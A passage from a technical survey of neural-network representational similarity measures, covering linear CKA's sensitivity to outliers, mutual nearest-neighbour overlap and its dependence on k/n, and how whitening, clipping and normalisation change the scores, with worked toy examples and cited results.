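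CKA ≈ d⁴ / (d⁴ + 100 × 1000²).

The score is 0.5 at d = 100 and 0.94 at d = 200, even though the representations share only the position of one input in a thousand. At d = 200, the extra feature accounts for only 29% of the variance.

Linear CKA can just as easily give a low score to two representations that match on almost every input. If we add the extra feature to only one of two identical copies of X, the score falls to about 1/√(1 + d⁴/10⁸), which is 0.71 at d = 100, 0.24 at d = 200 and 0.01 at d = 1,000. The other 999 inputs still have the same arrangement in both copies, and any linear classifier that gives the extra feature zero weight makes the same predictions on both.

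Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this second result. Take two copies of a centred representation and move a group of inputs, making up a share ρ of the total, by a distance c in one direction in one copy. As c grows, the Gram matrix of that copy comes to record little besides which inputs moved, and linear CKA between the copies approaches

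ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖m‖² / v) × √PR.

Here m is the group's mean position before the move, and v is the average squared distance of all the inputs from the overall mean. PR is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions as the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For one typical input out of 1,000, with a participation ratio of 100, the limit is about 0.01. The formula doesn't depend on the direction of the move. If the group is a class that a hyperplane separates from the rest, moving it directly away from the hyperplane can therefore make CKA fall sharply, even though the same classifier still works with the same margin.

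Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, drawing 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moving one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and the altered data soon fell below 0.2, and its limit according to the formula is about 0.11. RBF CKA at the median bandwidth fell too. At 0.2 times the median it didn't change, but that setting had done worst among the CKA versions in the layer-matching test. They then took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and moved a whole class without crossing the boundaries that a linear classifier had found. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier still got over 90% of the images right in both versions. Moving just one image out of 10,000 also lowered the score, but the image had to move much farther.

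These low scores reflect a real change in the distances between inputs, which are what linear CKA measures. But a low score is not evidence that the two layers are useful for different things. High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and with those of an untrained one, although their filters looked nothing alike.

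The same paper shows that someone can set the scores almost at will. Davari and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network to preserve its outputs while moving its table of CKA values between layers towards a chosen target. They made all the layers look alike, made them look as different as possible, and made the table resemble a drawing of a carrot. With linear CKA, accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. In the network with artificially similar layers, training had pushed part of one class far away from everything else, although the objective did not require this. The researchers add that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications.

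However, dominant inputs do arise in ordinary training. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that in very wide or deep image classifiers, many consecutive layers have linear CKA close to 1 with one another. They appear as a bright square, known as the block structure, on a heatmap of all pairs of layers. One interpretation was that these layers do almost nothing. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the block to a minority of images. Inside the block, one principal component holds most of the variance, so linear CKA is close to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Most images have small values on that component, but some have values orders of magnitude above the median. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds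 in another run of the same design.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block structure disappeared in all three runs they examined of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. This fits the calculation above. Layers within one network share their outliers, which pushes CKA towards 1, while separate training runs have different outliers, so CKA between their blocks is low. The outliers are a real property of these networks, since the dominant images produce unusually large activations, and the blocks also appear, though less strongly, with RBF and cosine kernels. But a block of high CKA scores isn't evidence that the layers treat the other 90% of images alike.

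More recent work has found the same sensitivity. Soares and colleagues took 10,000 activations from a vision transformer and moved 2% of them. CKA with the original activations fell to nearly zero as those points moved farther away. Islam and colleagues replaced the kernel with ones that keep only each input's nearest neighbours. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this weakened or removed the block structure, depending on the kernel.

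In many language models, one or two components determine the linear CKA score. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in models such as Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds. If two layers each have one component with half of the variance and 500 equal components with the rest, and they share only the large component, their linear CKA is 0.998. This may partly explain why linear CKA did not distinguish well between GPT-2's layers. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) addresses the problem by removing the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA, so its scores describe the remaining dimensions and aren't comparable with CKA on the full activations.

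## Mutual nearest neighbours: comparing who is close to whom

Large distances dominate linear CKA, but mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses distances only to decide which inputs count as neighbours.

### Definition and protocol

Write N_X(i) for the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X, leaving out i itself, and N_Y(i) for the same set in Y. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

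mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where |·| counts the members of a set. The score is 1 if every input has the same k neighbours in both representations, and 0 if no input has any neighbour in common. "Mutual" refers to the two representations. Input 2 can be a neighbour of input 1 without input 1 being a neighbour of input 2.

The standard protocol comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, who proposed that vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. To compare one of each, they proceed as follows:

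1. Take 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Give the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, so that row i of X belongs to an image and row i of Y to its caption.
2. Reduce each layer's output to one vector per input. For the vision model this is the class token, a position that summarises the image. For the language model it is the average over all the tokens in the caption.
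3. Clip unusually large activations.
4. Divide each vector by its length.
5. Find the k = 10 nearest neighbours of every input and compute the overlap.
6. Repeat for every pair of layers, and for all layers joined together, and report the highest score.

Activations are clipped because transformers have a few features with extremely large values, which would otherwise determine which inputs count as nearest neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) pool the absolute activations from all the model's layers for each input and find their 95th percentile, then average these percentiles over the inputs to get a single threshold for the model. They clip before normalising, whereas *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite order. The order matters because clipping a unit-length vector can make it shorter. When all vectors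 have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the nearest inputs are also those at the smallest angle.

Huh and colleagues turned to mKNN after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict because it compares the similarity of every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is a fair reason to look at neighbours, but the stronger trend with mKNN is less convincing than if they had chosen the score before seeing the CKA result. Across 78 vision models, most of the scores they tried correlated highly with one another.

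They also define a hybrid, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs where one is among the other's k nearest neighbours in both representations. When k is close to the number of inputs n, CKNNA is essentially CKA. Treating all the pairs it keeps as equally similar turns it into mKNN.

### Changes that keep every ranking

mKNN uses distances only to rank the other inputs from nearest to farthest for each input. If a change to a representation preserves these rankings, mKNN between the original and changed versions is 1 for every k, however much the change distorts the distances. At a single k, mKNN also doesn't depend on the order among the k nearest neighbours or among the remaining inputs.

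For example, let X = [10a, 2b, c] and Y = [1.2a, 1.1b, c], where a, b and c are the features from the worked pairs. In X, input 1 is 4.5 units from input 2, 20.1 from input 3 and 20.4 from input 4. In Y, the distances are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3. The order of neighbours is the same in X and Y for all four inputs, so mKNN is 1 at every k. Linear CKA is only 0.70, because in X input 2 is much closer to input 1 than inputs 3 and 4 are, but in Y it is only slightly closer.

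Shi and colleagues prove how far this can go. Take a representation with unit-length rows and replace every squared distance D by

2 − 2e^(−βD/2), with β > 0.

This function always increases with D, so every ranking survives. (The new Gram matrix is the RBF kernel of the old representation, with bandwidth σ = 1/√β.) When β is close to 0, the function is nearly a straight line through the origin and linear CKA is close to 1. As β grows, all the distances approach √2 and the Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix. Linear CKA with the identity is the trace of the centred Gram matrix divided by its size and by √(n − 1), so the score approaches

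√(PR / (n − 1)),

where PR is the participation ratio of the original representation. With an effective dimension of 10 and 1,001 inputs, linear CKA falls towards 0.1 while mKNN stays at 1. In the four-input example, the corresponding limit is about 0.6.

mKNN can also miss large movements that preserve only the nearest part of each ranking. Soares and colleagues take tight clusters that are far apart and move one whole cluster a long way without changing its shape. As long as k is smaller than the number of points in each cluster, every point keeps its neighbours and mKNN is 1. CKNNA is blind to the move for the same reason. The opposite change, shuffling the points inside a cluster, leaves linear CKA close to 1 but replaces many of the nearest neighbours.

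Outliers lower mKNN much less than linear CKA. In the earlier example, two copies of 1,000 inputs with 100 features were identical except that a single input in one copy was moved d units along a new feature. Linear CKA fell to 0.01 at d = 1,000. With Euclidean distance, the move adds d² to the squared distance from that input to every other, so its own neighbours stay the same and it only drops out of other inputs' neighbour sets. At k = 10, an input belongs to ten such sets on average, and losing it from ten sets lowers mKNN by 0.001. The input in the example started at the exact centre, about 10 units from the others, which were about 14 units from one another. It therefore belonged to nearly every set, and mKNN falls to about 0.9 when it drops out. Moving it farther doesn't lower mKNN any more.

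### Distortion and random disagreement

Two real representations will rarely have exactly the same rankings. Shi and colleagues therefore split the difference between them into a systematic distortion and a random part. Let D_X and D_Y be the tables of squared distances, which determine linear CKA because they determine the centred Gram matrices. Write

D_Y = φ(D_X) + R,

where φ is an increasing function and the entries of R are independent random errors with mean zero and variance σ². They prove that, with many inputs,

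CKA(X, Y) ≈ CKA_φ / √(1 + σ²/ς²).

Here CKA_φ is the score the distortion would give without errors, and ς is the root mean square of φ(D_X) after centring its rows and columns, which measures the overall spread of the distorted distances. The errors are unrelated to D_X, so they add almost nothing to the numerator of CKA, but they increase the size of one matrix in the denominator.

Linear CKA therefore reflects the full effect of a distortion but changes little under small random errors. The errors lower the score by 0.5% if σ is a tenth of ς, and by 29% if σ equals ς. φ has no effect on mKNN, but even small errors can change many of an input's nearest neighbours if many other inputs are nearly as close to it as the k-th neighbour.

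To find out which kind of difference occurs in practice, Shi and colleagues compared 136 pairs of vision and language models on the Wikipedia data. For each pair, they fitted one model's table of squared distances to the other's. At mid depth, rescaling explained a median of 68% of the discrepancy, and adding a constant explained another 19%. Allowing any increasing curve added only 0.04%, and about 10% remained even after fitting a separate curve for each input. They conclude that, after accounting for rescaling and a constant, these models differ more by random disagreement than by a monotone distortion. But adding a constant is also a monotone distortion, and it affects linear CKA, because adding a constant to every squared distance between different inputs is equivalent to giving each input a feature that no other input has. So these results rule out a strongly curved relationship between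 the distances, but monotone distortion could still lower CKA.

Theory gives a reason to expect curvature in some networks. Contrastive learning uses one of several objectives to train a network to put related inputs close together and unrelated ones apart. For an idealised model with finitely many possible inputs, Shi and colleagues prove that learners with two of these objectives end up with the same order of distances, related by the exponential distortion above. In that model, with enough data, mKNN reaches 1 while linear CKA stays below 1. The real image networks that Shi and colleagues trained with the two objectives on 500,000 images did not behave this way. All 64 pairs had different neighbour sets, and the best increasing curve removed only 15% of the discrepancy left after rescaling and adding a constant.

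### Stretching can replace every neighbour

In Pair A, X = [3a, b] and Y = [a, 3b]. The nearest neighbours in X are inputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4. In Y, they are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both representations, so **Pair A scores 0** at k = 1. In Pair B, X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c]. The nearest neighbours in both are 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, so **Pair B scores 1**. All the rows within each representation have the same length, so normalising them doesn't change either score.

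With k = 2, the ranking reverses and Pair A scores higher than Pair B. In Pair A, the two nearest neighbours of input 1 are inputs 2 and 3 in both representations, though in a different order. In Pair B, the second neighbour of input 1 is input 3 in X but input 4 in Y. The other inputs follow the same pattern.

| Pair | CCA | Linear CKA | mKNN, k = 1 | mKNN, k = 2 | mKNN, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
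| Pair A | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At k = 3 every input has all the others as neighbours, so the score is 1 whatever the data.

A linear map does not always disturb the neighbours. Suppose Y = XA, where A is an invertible matrix that stretches lengths by a factor of at least s and at most S, depending on the direction. Let D_k be the squared distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour in X. After the map, each of the k neighbours is at a squared distance of at most S²D_k, and every other input is at a squared distance of at least s²D_(k+1). The neighbour set must therefore survive if

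D_(k+1) / D_k > S² / s².

The right-hand side is A's condition number squared. Shi and colleagues prove this condition for linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their input with linear maps, but the argument works for any representation.

Real data rarely meet the condition. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of inputs within distance r grows like r^d, which makes the ratio on the left about (1 + 1/k)^(2/d). At k = 10, that is 1.04 in five dimensions and 1.02 in ten. A typical input then meets the condition only if A's largest stretch exceeds its smallest by less than about 2% in five dimensions, or 1% in ten. Pair A fails the condition at k = 1, where the ratio is 36/4 = 9 and S²/s² is 81.

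This condition is a worst-case guarantee, and neighbour sets often stay the same even when it isn't met. In Pair A at k = 2, the ratio is only 40/36, yet every neighbour set stays the same. Shi and colleagues also compared image classifiers at a layer that feeds a linear output, where the condition guaranteed the neighbours of at most 4.7% of inputs at k = 10. Yet with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all 96 pairs of training runs on 250,000 images agreed on neighbour sets within a preset tolerance.

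The preprocessing in the standard protocol also makes mKNN sensitive to changes it would otherwise ignore. Dividing each vector by its length removes the invariance to translation. In Pair A, adding 10 to the first feature of X gives the rows (13, 1), (13, −1), (7, 1) and (7, −1). The distances between rows stay the same, but by angle the nearest neighbour of input 1 is now input 3 instead of input 2, and the nearest neighbour of input 2 is now input 4. All four inputs now have the same nearest neighbour in X as in Y, so the score at k = 1 rises from 0 to 1. Clipping removes the invariance to rotation, because a rotation changes which activations exceed the threshold.

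### The share k/n sets the scale

The 10 nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of a set of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so the same k requires much finer distinctions in the larger set. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour may be the same other car in both the vision model and the language model, because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Both matches are reasonable, but the overlap is zero. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 Wikipedia items to a million, the average cosine similarity between an image and its ten nearest neighbours in one vision model rose from 0.72 to 0.89.

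Shi and colleagues explain the change in the score by counting the inputs that cross a boundary around a given input. In X, the boundary just encloses the input's k nearest neighbours. In Y, it lies at a chosen distance from the input, so some of those neighbours may fall outside it and some other inputs may fall inside. The number of neighbours that Y replaces always lies between these two counts. If we choose the distance at which the two expected counts are equal, and call that shared value κ, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ. The theorem requires the input's distances in Y to be independent of one another once its distances in X are known. This holds for fixed models on independently drawn inputs.

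Adding inputs at fixed k moves the boundary inward. What happens to mKNN then depends on how quickly the disagreement between the models shrinks at short distances. A heuristic version of the argument puts the share of replaced neighbours at about

(d/2) × (typical disagreement at the boundary / distance to the boundary),

where d is the dimension of the data. A 5% disagreement in ten dimensions would replace about a quarter of the neighbours. If the disagreement shrinks faster than the distance, mKNN rises towards 1 as inputs are added. If the two shrink in proportion, it levels off. If inputs that are almost identical in X remain some way apart in Y, it falls towards 0. Shi and colleagues state these three outcomes as a conjecture. The same reasoning predicts that mKNN stays about the same if k grows in proportion to n, because the boundary then stays where it is.

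They tested this on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, using nested sets of 256 to 16,384 images and layers at mid depth. At k = 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The table gives the slope of log mKNN against log n, and the change in mKNN this implies each time the number of images doubles. Its last row follows from the chance level for unrelated representations, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove is k/(n − 1) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

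| Type of pair | Median slope at k = 10 | Score after doubling n |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, two training runs | −0.01 | 99% of the previous score |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | 67% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 50% |

Two training runs of the same language model therefore agree about equally well at every scale in this range, while vision and language models agree much less on fine distinctions than on coarse ones. They still agree on some fine distinctions, since every vision–language pair scored at least 8.75 times chance with 16,384 images.

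At the same k/n, the median scores for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, so using 10 neighbours among 1,000 images typically gives nearly the same score as using 100 among 10,000. Scores for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 also agreed when Shi and colleagues replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which are trained to give each sentence a single useful vector. Some of this agreement is trivial, because at k = 100 and n = 256 the vision–language scores were only 1.1 times chance.

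These measurements are stronger evidence for the role of k/n than for the crossing formula's predictions of scores. Shi and colleagues planned to test these predictions but did not, because none of their methods for estimating the crossings passed a preliminary check. In an informal comparison, the formula predicted a slope of −0.24 for vision–language pairs, but the observed slope was −0.57. No pair showed a rising score, but their rule for classifying slopes would have missed a slow rise.

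The score also depends on the choice of layer. With k = 10 and 1,024 images, taking the vision features from the last layer instead of a middle layer raised the median vision–language score from 0.043 to 0.144. The scores still fell as the number of images grew, and Koepke and colleagues found the same fall on collections of a million or more items.

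## How whitening and other preprocessing change the scores

Linear CKA and mKNN both depend on how much a representation varies along each direction. Whitening makes the variation equal in every direction, so it changes what both scores measure. Simpler steps, such as dividing each activation vector by its length, can change the scores just as much.

### Whitening turns rotation invariance into linear invariance

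Let s be any score that is invariant to orthogonal transformations. Let Q_X again be the orthonormal basis for the columns of X, which equals whitened X up to a rotation and a factor of √n. Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that s(Q_X, Q_Y) is invariant to every invertible linear transformation of X or Y.

To see why, take any invertible matrix A. As in the proof for CCA, the orthonormal basis Q_XA for XA equals Q_X B for some matrix B, which is orthogonal because BᵀB = Q_XAᵀQ_XA = I. Since s is invariant to rotation, s(Q_XA, Q_Y) = s(Q_X B, Q_Y) = s(Q_X, Q_Y). The same argument works for Y. The proof uses no other property of s, so it applies to linear CKA, RBF CKA and mKNN.

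For linear CKA, the result is a score we already know. If X has p features and Y has q, with p no larger than q, then

CKA(Q_X, Q_Y) = ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² / (‖I_p‖ ‖I_q‖) = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p²) / √(pq),

because the squared entries of the p by p identity matrix I_p add up to p. The mean squared canonical correlation has the same numerator but divides it by p. Hence

linear CKA after whitening = √(p/q) × CCA.

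CCA and whitened CKA give the same score when the two layers have equal widths, but whitened CKA is lower when the widths differ. For example, if all 768 features of one layer lie in the span of another layer's 4,096 features, CCA is 1 but whitened CKA is 0.43. Whitened CKA reaches 1 only when the two spans coincide.

In Pair A, whitening turns both X = [3a, b] and Y = [a, 3b] into [a, b], which raises linear CKA from 0.22 to 1. In Pair B, it turns X = [10a, b] into [a, b] and Y = [10a, c] into [a, c]. These share one of their two directions, so linear CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0.5. Pair A now scores higher than Pair B, and both scores equal those of CCA.

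For mKNN, whitening changes the distance that decides who is a neighbour. If x_i and x_j are two rows of X, the squared distance between them after whitening is

(x_i − x_j) C⁻¹ (x_i − x_j)ᵀ.

Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the difference along each principal direction in units of that direction's standard deviation. Whitening turns the rectangles in both toy pairs into squares with sides of length 2, so every input has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. The score at k = 1 therefore depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the lower-numbered input, Pair A scores 1 and Pair B scores 0.5. If it picks at random, independently in each representation, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.25. At k = 2 there are no ties, and the scores are 1 and 0.5, the same as before whitening.

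### What whitening corrects and what it amplifies

Whitening keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. In the earlier example, two layers share one component that holds half of each layer's variance, and the rest is split equally among 500 unshared components in each layer. Their linear CKA is 0.998 before whitening and 1/501, or about 0.002, after.

Whitening also limits the influence of a single outlying input. In the earlier example, moving one input 1,000 units in one of two identical copies lowers linear CKA to 0.01. After whitening, linear CKA is 0.995 however far the input moves, because the move adds only one direction to the existing 100.

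Whitening can also make similar layers look different by giving noise the same weight as signal. Suppose two layers share 20 directions of variance 1, and each also has 480 directions of variance 0.0001 that are unrelated to the other layer. Linear CKA is almost exactly 1 before whitening and 20/500, or 0.04, after it. The lower score is fair if the network uses the information in the weak directions, but if they are noise, it hides a near-perfect match. Whitening can hide the match from a nearest-neighbour comparison too, because the 480 weak directions then account for 96% of the average squared distance between inputs.

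Whitening makes nearest neighbours meaningless when a representation has too many features for the number of inputs. With n inputs, a centred representation can have at most n − 1 independent features. At that limit, its whitened Gram matrix is nI − J, where J is a matrix of ones, so every pair of inputs is √(2n) apart. No input has a single nearest neighbour, and any ranking that a program returns comes from rounding errors or its rule for ties. This can easily happen in practice. For example, Shi and colleagues compared models on 1,024 captioned images, and their Pythia language models have between 512 and 4,096 features. Gröger and colleagues note that the limit of n − 1 independent features also affects the scores that CCA gives to unrelated representations.

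### Partial whitening

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, proposed whitening only partly, with a parameter α between 0 and 1. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, write the idea as replacing the covariance matrix C by

(1 − α)C + αI

wherever whitening would use C, and interpret the change as a penalty on the weights of a linear probe. A direction with variance v then has variance

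v / ((1 − α)v + α).

At α = 0 every direction has variance 1, and linear CKA becomes CCA, apart from the factor for unequal widths. At α = 1 the representation is unchanged. Between these values, partial whitening nearly equalises the directions whose variance is far above α/(1 − α), while directions far below it stay weak. In the example with 480 weak directions, α = 0.01 gives a linear CKA of 0.998.

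In Pair A, the variances are 9 and 1 in X and 1 and 9 in Y. At α = 0.5, the variance of 9 becomes 9/5 = 1.8 and the variance of 1 stays at 1, so linear CKA is

2 × 1.8 × 1 / (1.8² + 1²) = 3.6/4.24 = 0.85.

| α | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full whitening) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 (no whitening) | 0.22 | 0.9999 |

The ranking of the two pairs switches at α of about 0.54, but that number means little by itself, because adding αI to C makes the score depend on the units of the activations. At α = 0.5, Pair A scores 0.99996 if all its activations are multiplied by 10, and 0.24 if they are divided by 10. Partial whitening therefore loses linear CKA's invariance to isotropic scaling, unless the researcher first rescales every representation to a standard size. For example, if the activations are rescaled so that the average variance per feature is 1, Pair A scores 0.49 at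 α = 0.5.

The score also depends on the formula used for partial whitening. In their main text, Williams and colleagues mix the identity with the whitening matrix itself, αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2). This version gives the same results at α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 0.5 it gives Pair A a linear CKA of 0.36 instead of 0.85.

Partial whitening is equivalent to the canonical ridge from the section on linear CKA, with κ = nα/(1 − α), so choosing α presents the same difficulty as choosing κ. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses α = 0, on the grounds that the extra invariances make layers of different shapes and types easier to compare.

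### Evidence for and against whitening

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) make the main experimental case against full whitening in *GULP*. Their distance between representations uses C + λI, which matches partial whitening with λ = α/(1 − α) up to a constant factor. They scale every representation to a total variance of 1, so we can read λ as a share of the variance. They see the free parameter as an advantage because changing it lets them compare networks at different resolutions.

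Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained fully connected networks, 100 to 1,000 units wide and 1 to 10 layers deep, to recognise handwritten digits. At λ = 10⁻⁶, which is close to full whitening, the distances mostly reflected the rank of the representations, and wide, shallow networks were the furthest apart. At λ = 0.01 the networks grouped by depth, and at λ = 1 the results resembled those of CKA. In a second experiment with pretrained image classifiers, larger values of λ also separated the main families of architectures better. They conclude that whitening appears to make a distance worse overall.

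Part of the result about rank follows from their formula. With full whitening, the squared distance is p + q − 2(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …). This is not divided by the width, so two wide layers can be further apart than two narrow ones even when the wide layers are much better correlated. For example, two layers with 1,000 directions each and a mean squared correlation of 0.9 have a squared distance of 200, while two layers with 100 directions each and a mean squared correlation of 0.1 have a squared distance of 180. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence against whitened CKA, which is divided by the widths, than against their distance at small λ.

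More recent evidence is mixed. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues for whitening. It applies linear maps to the representations of an image classifier and compensates for them elsewhere in the network so that its function stays the same. The more unevenly a map stretches the features, the more the cosine similarities change and the fewer inputs keep their nearest neighbours. Whitening removes this effect, because the whitened versions of a representation X and its mapped version XA differ only by a rotation. In one experiment, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. Whitening equalises these variances by definition, so this result isn't evidence that whitened distances are more useful. It does show how much whitening can amplify weak directions, since the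 variance of the weakest direction grew by a factor of about 2,400 relative to that of the strongest.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) measures the stability of cosine distances within a single representation. Whitening lowered the stability score from 0.98 to 0.50, even with a small amount of regularisation. The paper attributes the drop to amplified noise, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that the low-variance directions that whitening amplifies were noise.

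Full whitening therefore makes sense when representations that differ only by a linear map should count as the same, and there are many more inputs than features. For wide layers and about a thousand inputs, partial whitening is easier to defend, as long as the researcher fixes the scale of the activations and checks that the conclusion holds for several values of α.

### Centring, standardising and outlier dimensions

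Centring the data first makes no difference to CCA and linear CKA, which already include that step, but it matters for scores based on cosine similarity. *Geometric Stability* reports that after a representation's 30 strongest principal components were removed, its stability score was 0.276 without centring and 0.417 with it. Bias-corrected CKA with the original representation was −0.076 either way. Shi and colleagues found that centring features instead of clipping them raised mKNN between vision models and sentence encoders by a median of 9%.

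In both toy pairs, standardising each feature is the same as whitening, because the features within each representation are uncorrelated. When features are correlated, the two differ, and the result of standardising depends on the choice of axes. Earlier we rotated X in Pair A to [(9a + b)/√10, (3b − 3a)/√10]. Standardising these two features leaves them correlated at −0.62, and linear CKA with the standardised Y is 0.85 instead of 1. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a score that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual features must ignore every invertible linear map.

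The usual reason for standardising is that a few features of a language model can be far larger than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied these outlier dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, in four early language models with 768 features per layer: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per feature,

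cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so they could work out how much each feature contributed. They averaged the contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a single feature supplied about 99% or more of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the largest contributor had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

A large constant activation would make all the tokens look alike without affecting which pairs are more similar than others, and centring would remove it. So Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the outliers affected the differences between pairs. They deleted the feature that contributed most and checked how well the new similarities between tokens predicted the old ones. In the final layer of XLNet, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In the final layer of GPT-2,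 they explained 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. Early layers hardly changed. Euclidean distance, which centring doesn't change, gave similar results, so centring alone doesn't solve the problem.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the models' predicted words changed. The features that dominated cosine similarity had much less influence on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. These features correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Standardising the representations made cosine similarity agree better with human judgements of word similarity and removed the apparent decline in the quality of later layers.

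Among later models, one or two components dominate the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but not those of Llama-3-8B, according to the *Model Internal Sleuthing* results described earlier. Standardising every model by default therefore has a drawback, because it gives a feature that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot.

### Unit length and clipping

Dividing each activation vector by its length removes differences in length between inputs. This is part of the standard mKNN protocol, and some researchers also do it before linear CKA. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025), for example, normalises the vectors this way before using linear CKA to train one network to match another. The step limits the influence of outlying inputs, because no two vectors of length 1 are more than 2 units apart.

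This normalisation divides each row by a different number, so it isn't a linear map of the features and can change even CCA. It also makes the scores depend on the origin, as the mKNN score did when we added 10 to the first feature of X in Pair A. Without normalisation, that shift leaves CCA at 1 and linear CKA at 0.22. Normalising the rows first lowers CCA to 0.96 and raises linear CKA to 0.91. After the shift, the feature a mostly affects the length of the rows, and normalisation removes nearly all of that variation. The remaining variation is mostly in b, the strong feature in Y. Centring before normalising prevents this.

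Clipping, which caps the largest activations, can change a study's conclusion. Shi and colleagues compared five BLOOMZ language models (0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters) with 17 vision models on the 1,024 captioned images. For each vision model, they calculated the rank correlation between the score and the size of the language model, then averaged these correlations to get a trend. A trend of 1 means that similarity to the vision models always rises with language model size, and −1 means that it always falls. All the scores are from layers at mid depth, with the chance level subtracted.

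| Preprocessing | CKA trend | mKNN trend | Range of mean CKA scores | Range of mean mKNN scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, then unit length | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.113–0.130 | 0.034–0.041 |
| Unit length only | −1.00 | −0.92 | 0.007–0.014 | 0.018–0.024 |

Both rows use the same models, images and layers. Without clipping, CKA fell at every step up in size for all 17 vision models. But the differences between sizes are small, and there are only five sizes. The rising CKA trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117), and the p-values for the other three trends, between 0.017 and 0.033, aren't corrected for the number of tests.

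The same study contains a broader comparison, which uses the highest linear CKA over all pairs of layers and doesn't subtract the chance level.

| Language models | Number of sizes | CKA trend with clipping | CKA trend without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | −0.26 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Without clipping, the trend is lower in all four families, but it changes sign only in the two families with three models each, where even a perfect trend could be due to chance. Pythia, the family with the most model sizes, still shows a clear rise.

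Discarding weak directions had far less effect than clipping. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its 128 strongest principal components, the BLOOMZ trend in chance-corrected CKA didn't change at mid depth and fell by only 0.07 at the last layer. This fits the formula for linear CKA, which gives weak directions almost no weight. Clipping changes the largest activations, which most influence both linear CKA and cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues therefore treat preprocessing as part of a score's definition, so CKA with clipping and CKA without it are different measurements.

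## What each invariance implies for linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier trained on frozen activations to predict a label, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Researchers use probes to test what information is easily available in a layer. A similarity score can replace a probe only if both ignore the same transformations, and what a probe ignores depends on how the researcher trains it.

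### Penalties, classifiers and early stopping

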